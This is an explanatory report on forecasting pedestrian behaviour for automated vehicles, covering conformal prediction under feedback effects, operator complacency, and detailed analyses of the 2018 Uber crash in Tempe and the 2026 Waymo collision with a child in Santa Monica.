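Pedestrians respond to how a car moves. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews evidence that pedestrians often read a slower approach as a sign that the car is yielding, and are more likely to cross if it stops further away. In a Leeds simulator experiment with 64 participants, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), the vehicle's movement influenced pedestrians' decisions more than any other factor.

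The safety argument is circular because the forecast determines how the car drives, the car's driving influences what the pedestrian does, and what she does determines whether the forecast was right. Engineers who measured forecast errors with one version of the driving software can't assume that the errors will stay the same with the next version.

In an invented example, a predictor draws a circle with a 50-centimetre radius around the place where it expects a pedestrian to be in one second. The circle misses 2% of pedestrians who keep walking and 32% of those who hesitate or turn back. Engineers calibrate the predictor with a cautious car, then release a planner that leaves pedestrians less room.

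| | Keep walking | Hesitate or turn back | Region misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Bolder planner | 60% | 40% | 14% |

Coverage falls from 95% to 86% even though the predictor hasn't changed. If the engineers enlarge the region until it covers 95% again, the car has to avoid a larger area and brakes earlier. Pedestrians then hesitate less, so the new region is bigger than necessary. If the engineers shrink it to recover the lost speed, the car brakes later and coverage falls again.

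### Planning around conformal regions

Lindemann and colleagues (2023) combined conformal prediction with a planner that keeps a vehicle out of the resulting regions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a version that works as follows:

1. Engineers record many complete encounters and run the predictor on them.
2. They give each encounter a single score, its worst forecast error over every person and every moment, after scaling the errors so that short and long forecasts are comparable.
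3. They use split conformal prediction to choose regions large enough that, say, 95% of new encounters will contain no miss at all.
4. The planner finds a path that avoids every region, carries out its first step, then makes new forecasts and plans again.

If the planner can always find such a path, the vehicle has at least a 95% chance of getting through the whole encounter without a collision. This is more useful than a guarantee for one forecast at a time, but it assumes that people behave as they did in the recordings, whatever the vehicle does.

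*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) describes Lindemann's method as "ignoring feedback effects". Its controller uses a barrier rule like the one Busellato and colleagues used for a robot arm, with an added safety margin. *Conformal risk control* limits the average size of a loss, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits how often a miss occurs. The loss here is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin, and Gonzales and colleagues limit its average to 0.01. A small neural network then adjusts the margin to the situation.

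They tested it in five simulated crowd scenarios, with 100 runs each:

| Controller | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule that ignores uncertainty | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Adjustable margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjustable margin works much better than a rule that ignores uncertainty, but the robot still fell slightly short of its 99% safety target. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that sets the margin. Another possible cause is that the published algorithm leaves out an addition to the margin that their theorem requires. An average excess of 0.01 guarantees only that an excess above 1 occurs no more than 1% of the time, so the theorem adds 1 to the margin to reach 99%. For a robot and a person standing still, that would mean keeping about 1.4 metres apart instead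 of 1 metre.

The 99% target also applies to each time step. If steps were independent, a robot that met it exactly would violate the constraint at least once in 55% of 80-step runs.

Gonzales and colleagues trained their model of human behaviour on recordings of crowds without robots, so the simulated people had no chance to learn this robot's habits. They warn that their method will perform worse under distribution shift and leave that problem to future work.

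### Regions that widen after a miss

*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès developed, keeps correcting the region while the machine runs. In a simple version, the radius changes after every forecast:

new radius = old radius + η × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person ended up outside the region and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η sets how fast the radius changes. With α at 5% and η at 20 centimetres, the radius grows by 19 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after a success.

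The guarantee needs no assumption about how people behave, apart from a limit on how wrong a forecast can be. Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

miss rate − α = (final radius − first radius) ÷ (ηT)

If no forecast is wrong by more than 2 metres, the radius stays between roughly 0 and 2.2 metres, so the miss rate over 1,000 forecasts must fall within about 1.1 percentage points of 5%. This holds even if people change their behaviour because of the machine.

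The guarantee covers only the average miss rate. Suppose that, repeatedly, 19 pedestrians stay on the pavement and the twentieth steps into the road. The region shrinks by 19 centimetres over the 19 easy forecasts, misses the person who steps out, and grows back by 19 centimetres. It can miss every person who steps into the road while its miss rate stays at exactly the 5% target. Rahaman and colleagues make the same criticism, that an average over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

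### Regions with room for a limited shift

In robust conformal prediction, engineers assume a limit on how far behaviour can shift and enlarge the prediction region in advance to cover the worst case within that limit.

How much margin engineers add depends on how they measure the shift. One measure, *total variation*, is the largest change in the probability of any event. If a shift can change probabilities by at most 3 percentage points, engineers who calibrate for 2% misses will stay within 5%. In the bolder planner example, misses rose by 9 points, which is more than the whole 5% allowance, so no finite region could guarantee 95% coverage against every shift of that size.

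Rahaman and colleagues instead limit how much larger the forecast errors themselves can become. If a change in behaviour makes no error more than 30 centimetres larger, adding 30 centimetres to the radius preserves the coverage. They also reduce the allowance by training a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for current conditions, such as traffic density. The region then has to cover only the difference between the model's errors and the real ones.

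They tested this in a simulated corridor with two other moving agents and ten shifted patterns of movement. The robust regions met the 90% coverage target in all ten, with almost no safety violations. Regions calibrated only on the original pattern often led to violations when the vehicle planned its route just once. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even where the regions still missed. With enough artificial errors generated, each planning step took less than half a second. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers up to 70 centimetres in that time.

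The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the size of the shift, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without some prior knowledge. They estimate the size from data gathered in the new conditions or similar ones. They leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work, so their experiments don't cover pedestrians who learn that a car always stops.

### Recalibrating after each small change

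Developers can limit the circularity by changing the machine a little at a time. Suppose the current region has a radius of 50 centimetres, and engineers have good evidence that the next software release will increase any forecast error by at most 4 centimetres. They release it with a 54-centimetre region, record new encounters and recalibrate before the next change. The coverage guarantee holds for each release if the 4-centimetre limit is right.

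Recalibration also changes how the car drives, so repeated recalibration may or may not settle on a radius. If each extra centimetre of radius changes the radius needed by half a centimetre, an 8-centimetre correction leads to one of 4 centimetres, then 2, and the corrections shrink towards zero. The corrections grow if each extra centimetre changes the radius needed by more than a centimetre.

The 4-centimetre limit is a claim about people and needs evidence, perhaps from a test track or from earlier releases. Timing the measurements is harder because pedestrians may take months to notice that a car has become more assertive. Encounters recorded in the first week after a release therefore mostly show old habits. Each release also needs new data, about 30,000 independent encounters if the target is a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

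### Becoming cautious when surprised

Fisac and colleagues (2018) took a different approach, in which a robot keeps track of how well its model explains the person in front of it. The model assumes that people usually choose actions that bring them closer to a goal:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

A high β means the person nearly always takes the best action for that goal, while a β of zero means every action is equally likely. The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule as it watches her move. When she does something unlikely under the model, the robot shifts its belief towards a low β, its forecast spreads out, and the planner keeps the robot further away from her.

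Suppose a woman can walk towards a door, with a value of 0, or away from it, with a value of −1. The robot initially assigns a 95% probability to β being 5 and a 5% probability to β being 0, so it predicts about a 3% chance that she will walk away. If she takes one step away, the probability that β is 0 rises to 80%, and the robot predicts a 40% chance that her next step will also be away from the door.

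Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person. They combined the forecasts with a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter could stray from its planned path, which gave a limit on the probability of collision. That limit is valid only if the model, with its uncertainty about β, describes the person well enough.

The method's great advantage is that it reacts to one person within a few steps, without needing thousands of new recordings. It is also the only one of these replies that responds to the individual. But it becomes cautious only after a surprising movement, and a pedestrian who lunges in front of a car may make only one. It works best for people who behave oddly for a while, such as someone walking around a spill that the robot cannot see.

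### What monitoring can catch

A developer can record every forecast and compare it with where the person went a moment later. In the example of the bolder planner, the comparison would usually reveal the problem within 100 encounters, because the engineers would expect about 5 misses and see about 14.

An increase in rare misses takes much longer to detect. If the miss rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, engineers need about 130,000 independent encounters for a 90% chance of noticing, assuming they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each trip included one pedestrian encounter, Waymo's 15 million trips a year would supply that many in just over three days. A single robot arm that workers approach 200 times a day would need almost two years.

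An overall miss rate can also hide a change in one place, such as outside schools, just as overall coverage can hide failures for wheelchair users. Developers therefore need to monitor each place and each group separately.

People's behaviour can become more dangerous without increasing forecast errors. Suppose pedestrians gradually start stepping out 1.5 seconds ahead of a car instead of three, and the developer keeps retraining the predictor on new recordings. The forecasts stay accurate and the miss rate doesn't change, but the car has half as much time to brake. The developer could detect this by recording the gaps people accept and how hard the car has to brake.

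Crash statistics are a useful check on the overall result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in four American cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. Any harm from bolder pedestrians has so far been too small to cancel that advantage. But crash reports leave out people who stepped in front of a car that stopped in time, and the institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

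Developers can test whether new software changes people's behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same streets at the same time. This works for immediate reactions, such as hesitating when a car creeps forward. It can't isolate what people learn over months, because pedestrians can't tell which version is approaching and bring the same expectations to both. To measure this learning, a developer would have to compare cities where the new version is common with cities that have only the old one, and account for the cities' other differences.

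## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She was crossing away from a crosswalk, a familiar behavior that the car's forecasting software did not allow for. Her safety then depended on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down.

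The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and software. At the time of the crash, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes.

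### The last six seconds

Investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's own data. The speed limit was 45 mph, or 72 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
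| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
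| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then held back braking for a second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had lost a little speed before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

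### Why the forecasts were wrong

The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then forecast possible paths from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

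The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast that they would cross, by extending their observed movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Each time the software reclassified an object, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it predicted the object's path from the goal assigned to the new class. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the pedestrian walked well over a metre towards the car's lane. The software then reclassified her as a vehicle and predicted that she would stay where she was.

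Her actual movement was easy to forecast. She entered the lane to the car's left about 3.9 seconds before impact and reached the car's own lane about 2.4 seconds later. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. Given her positions up to 3.9 seconds before impact, the constant-velocity model that Schöller and colleagues tested would have predicted that she would be about 2.5 metres into the car's lane at the moment of impact, close to where the car hit her.

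Some press accounts merge the two faults. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB report suggests the same, but its detailed analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing there. The faults needed separate repairs, because better classification would not have supplied the missing goal, and adding the goal would not have helped a person whom the software kept classifying as a vehicle or a bicycle.

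### Why the car held back its brakes

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. So they limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and capped its rate of increase at 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the wait began.

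If the hazard was still there after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. If the software had started braking then, within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph, because the braking would have reached full strength only at the last moment. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have slowed the car but not prevented the collision. Full braking from that point, at the 0.92 g that police calculated for the car on that road, would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes responded instantly.

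The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not prioritize between two competing commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided these problems but left the operator as the only backup.

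### The operator as a second human model

Uber's safety argument relied on a second assumption about people, that an attentive operator would notice the software's mistakes and act in time. In the formula from the start of this report, the operator's job was to keep P(harm | outside) low when a pedestrian did something the predictor left out.

The NTSB found from video that the operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment on that trip, there was about a one in three chance that she was looking away.

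Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure assumes that the operator would have seen her only once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It also looks cautious, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 3.9, as if the car would keep its speed while braking. At full speed, the car covers its stopping distance in about 1.1 seconds, so the operator would have had closer to 2.7 seconds.

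The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to *automation complacency*, a decline in how well people monitor a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She also deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a television programme at the wheel, and we can't tell from one person's conduct how much complacency contributed. But the research the NTSB cites is consistent across aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and it also applies to people who supervise AI systems.

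Complacency undermines the usual calculation of a backup's benefit. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the operator misses 5% of them, which gives one uncorrected error in 20,000 hours. Engineers then make the software ten times as reliable, but the operator, who now almost never has to intervene, misses 30% of the errors. That gives one uncorrected error in about 33,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement in the software makes the car and operator together only 1.7 times as reliable. Engineers need to remeasure the operator's miss rate, like forecast errors, for each new version of the software.

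### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording simpler and the change let the company run more cars. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

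Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the rest. These cases should have warned Uber that the assumption of attentiveness was failing, but it could not tell how often, because it kept records only when it found a violation and did not know how many checks it had made. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

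Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, warned executives that several backup drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained" (Fortune, 2018). He recommended better training and more than one operator in each car, and said that Uber could cut its test fleet by up to 85% (Smart Cities Dive).

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her. She was looking away from the road in both accounts, so Uber's safety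 argument, which relied on her attention, fails either way. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messages were distracting her.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in the operator's position. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had told its operators to watch the road continuously, and an operator who did so would have had seconds to respond. Uber had not tested whether people can keep that up for a whole shift.

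### How the common explanations hold up

Faulty sensors are the weakest explanation. The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system reported no sensor failures. The idea that she was invisible probably comes from the dashboard video, in which she appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than the video shows. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet.

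Each of three other changes would probably have prevented the death:

| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watching the road | Crash avoided or less severe | NTSB analysis of sight lines and braking |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking starts more than 4 seconds before the original impact; crash avoided | Uber's simulation using data from the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulated versions; impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation, assuming perfect sensors |

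Uber and Volvo were each assessing their own product, but an independent test supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The operator's inattention explains why nobody corrected the software that night, but not why the software needed correcting or why one distracted person was enough to make the whole system fail. Poor safety management explains more, because Uber had tested neither of its assumptions about people. *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018)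 similarly argues that no company has a perfect car at this stage, and that Uber's real failure was its system for safety drivers.

The NTSB found that Herzberg's own conduct also contributed to the crash. Arizona law required her to give way, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Her conduct has little bearing on the software's design, because the NTSB also says that testers in cities should anticipate people crossing between intersections. Uber's software did not account for such crossings. More than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, according to a statement by NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attached to the report.

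### Checks that would have exposed the missing behaviour

Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they regularly met on the road. The easiest check would have been to compare the operators' training scenarios with the software's list of goals. A reviewer who did so would have found that the list left out jaywalking, which Uber already considered likely.

Engineers could also have replayed recordings of jaywalkers through the software and compared each forecast with where the person went. They would have had to score jaywalkers separately from other pedestrians. They would also have had to follow each person across changes of classification, because the software would otherwise have counted one badly forecast person as several new objects, each with too short a history to reveal the error.

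Uber could also have run a track test by sending a motorised dummy, pushing a bicycle, across the road in front of a car that the software was driving. It already used motorised dummies to train operators. Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that software always be required to pass track and offline tests before it went on the road, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

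More driving would have been a poor substitute. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole loop. By the 3/n rule, that distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below about one in 187,000 miles, a limit nearly 500 times the rate for human drivers. The record also includes every time an operator braked for a jaywalker, so it reflects the software and an alert operator together. The fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents also gave little warning, because in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

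Uber could have checked its operators using only video it already had. If a supervisor had looked at ten random moments from Vasquez's last trip, the chance of seeing her look down at least once would have been 98%. A larger sample across all operators would have let Uber estimate how often its human backup was unavailable.

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with an operator inside, so nobody outside Uber had to ask for evidence that the car was safe. The NTSB criticised the state for not changing this after the crash.

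### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

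Uber again put two people in each car. A camera tracked the gaze of the operator in the driver's seat, and if they looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and set up a separate safety department. These measures respond to inattention as it happens, which is much better than assuming it won't happen, but a camera can't tell whether someone facing the road is paying attention. Driverless cars have since removed the operator, so their safety depends more on the predictor.

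The lower speed may have been the most dependable change. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so its software has to predict what people will do over a much shorter time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it tested only at speeds up to 25 mph, so the results don't show whether this would hold at 45 mph, the speed the cars had been driving in Tempe.

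The simulation in which the new software avoided the crash has a similar limit. Engineers knew what Herzberg had done when they changed the software, so the result shows that they fixed the known fault, but not how many other common behaviours the software still failed to account for.

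## The 2026 Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 km/h to under 10 km/h) before it hit her, and her injuries were minor. Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, it braked quickly and hard for the person in front of it. The main dispute is whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

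NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account, using video from the car and a school security camera. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left into 24th Street, where five cars in the opposite lane were queuing for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth car on the side away from the traffic, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The front right of the Waymo, near the headlight, hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911.

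Earlier accounts said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB described a queue of cars, which is slightly less favourable to Waymo because a queue outside a school at drop-off time is an obvious place for children to get out. In Waymo's favour, police said she crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

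The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Given these distances, the car could have obeyed both limits, although Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it was probably breaking the lower one moments before the crash. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it started braking about 3.6 metres before the impact. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph over the remaining 8 metres or so by accelerating gently, at about 0.75 m/s². The car's speed record would show whether it broke the limit in the school zone.

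### What the regulator is asking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that can order vehicle recalls, opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact.

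Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB released preliminary findings in March and has not named a probable cause. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA investigation without reporting an outcome. The California Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Highway Patrol also met with Waymo to review the crash, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

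"Appropriate caution" has no numerical definition, so to decide whether 17 mph was cautious enough, someone has to specify what the car should have expected from a child it couldn't detect.

### What to expect behind a stopped SUV

A child could run out from behind almost any parked car. A car that had to rule out every such collision would have to drive very slowly on most city streets, so designers allow only for *reasonably foreseeable behaviour*, which excludes some behaviour that is physically possible.

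*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) tries to turn this idea into formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published it in 2017. Its best-known formula gives the gap that a car should keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

The car behind travels at speed v and takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at α. It then brakes at b or harder. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes no harder than B. Each of these limits is an assumption about what a driver will do.

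Someone crossing the road has no speed along it, so the last term is zero and the formula gives the car's ordinary stopping distance. Waymo has not said how long its car took to respond. If the car took 0.2 seconds, did not accelerate and braked at 7 m/s², it needed 5.6 metres to stop from 17 mph. On the same assumptions, it had about 5.1 metres before reaching the child, half a metre less than it needed.

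RSS has a separate rule for blocked views. The car must allow for someone behind the obstruction, but it may assume that the hidden person moves no faster than some reasonable limit. A simplified version shows how much depends on that limit. Suppose a hidden child runs at speed u and has to cover a sideways gap w to reach the car's path, which takes her w/u seconds. At a constant speed the car covers v × w/u in that time. If its stopping distance is no longer than this, then wherever the car is when she appears, it can either stop before her or get past before she arrives:

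vρ + v² ÷ (2b) ≤ v × w/u, which gives v ≤ 2b(w/u − ρ)

With a gap of 1.5 metres and the same response time and braking as before, the highest safe speeds are:

| Assumed speed of the hidden child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 1.07 s | 27 mph |
| 2 m/s (hurrying) | 0.75 s | 17 mph |
| 3 m/s (running) | 0.50 s | 9 mph |
| 4 m/s (running fast) | 0.38 s | 5 mph |

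On these figures, 17 mph is the right speed if a hidden child hurries, but nearly double the right speed if the child runs at 3 m/s, as most nine-year-olds can. The real gap in Santa Monica may have been wider or narrower than 1.5 metres, and the calculation ignores children who run into the side of a passing car. But any similar calculation will be this sensitive to the child's speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values in RSS for regulators to set. Mobileye uses the RSS rules in its own driving software, but they have no legal force by themselves.

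IEEE 2846-2022, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, drew on RSS and went further by listing the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users in a set of common situations, including ones with blocked views. For example, the developer may have to state a pedestrian's highest speed. The standard does not prescribe the values, so two developers could both follow it while one assumes that hidden children move at 2 m/s and the other assumes 4 m/s.

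The United Nations rules use a "competent and careful" human driver as the benchmark for automated cars. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), but only if nothing hides the pedestrian from view. Its guidance also includes a numerical model of a careful driver, designed for cases where another vehicle cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 17 mph, this driver would travel 8.7 metres before braking and would very probably have hit the girl at that speed.

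The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a much broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. It keeps the competent and careful driver as a general standard and requires the manufacturer to show, with a safety case, that the car meets it. The regulation could not have applied to the January collision, which happened before the adoption date, and the United States does not use the UN's system of vehicle approval in any case.

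In practice, the manufacturer chooses the numbers it assumes about a hidden child, and a regulator reviews them after somebody has been hit. I think the review should come first, because the numbers are easy to state in advance and a certifier could ask for them. The certifier would also need to know where and when the manufacturer uses stricter numbers, since using the same ones on all streets would either slow traffic everywhere or be too lax outside schools.

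Waymo's case is weakest on what was foreseeable. The car had just stopped in front of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and a line of waiting cars nearby, so a child was much more likely to run out there than on an ordinary street. Waymo can fairly reply that its car was already traveling 8 mph below the legal limit. How much credit it deserves for that depends partly on how fast human drivers go in the same place.

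### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

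The difficult part of such a model is the response time. In a laboratory, researchers can time people from the moment a light turns red. In traffic there is often no single signal, because a car ahead may slow gradually or drift towards the lane. Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed a solution in 2022 in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. They start the clock when events begin to contradict what the driver had good reason to expect. The method works roughly as follows:

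1. Analysts study recordings of real crashes and near crashes. In each one they mark when the surprising evidence began and when it had become clear.
2. They note when the driver began to brake or swerve.
3. They fit a model to these times, in which drivers respond sooner if the evidence arrives suddenly and later if it builds up slowly.
4. For a new event, they mark the same points. The model supplies a response time, and a simulation then applies the brakes as a human driver would.

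The recordings came from SHRP2, a large American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. This gives the model an advantage over laboratory figures, because the drivers weren't expecting a test and the danger was real. The work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Waymo has also run NIEON through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, in place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 collisions (62.5%), and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). NIEON is therefore a demanding benchmark, and it responds far faster than the careful driver in UN Regulation 157. Waymo deserves credit for comparing its software with a better-than-average driver. But the Arizona study compares two simulations, so nobody can check whether a real attentive driver would have avoided those 10 crashes.

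To get 14 mph for Santa Monica, Waymo puts the model driver in a car approaching at 17 mph, lets the girl run out as she did, and calculates the speed left when the car reaches her. It has published the result without the steps, though the speeds allow a rough reconstruction. At a constant deceleration a over a distance s,

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2as

A car braking at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The model driver therefore began braking 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. That is a plausible difference between an attentive person and a computer that monitors every direction at once.

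The result is sensitive to those 0.3 seconds. A model driver who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later would have hit her at 16 mph. Attentive people's reaction times differ by more than that. The result also depends on whether the analysts start the clock when the girl's head first showed beyond the bonnet or when it became obvious that she wasn't going to stop. Waymo could answer both doubts by publishing a range of impact speeds and the moments it marked.

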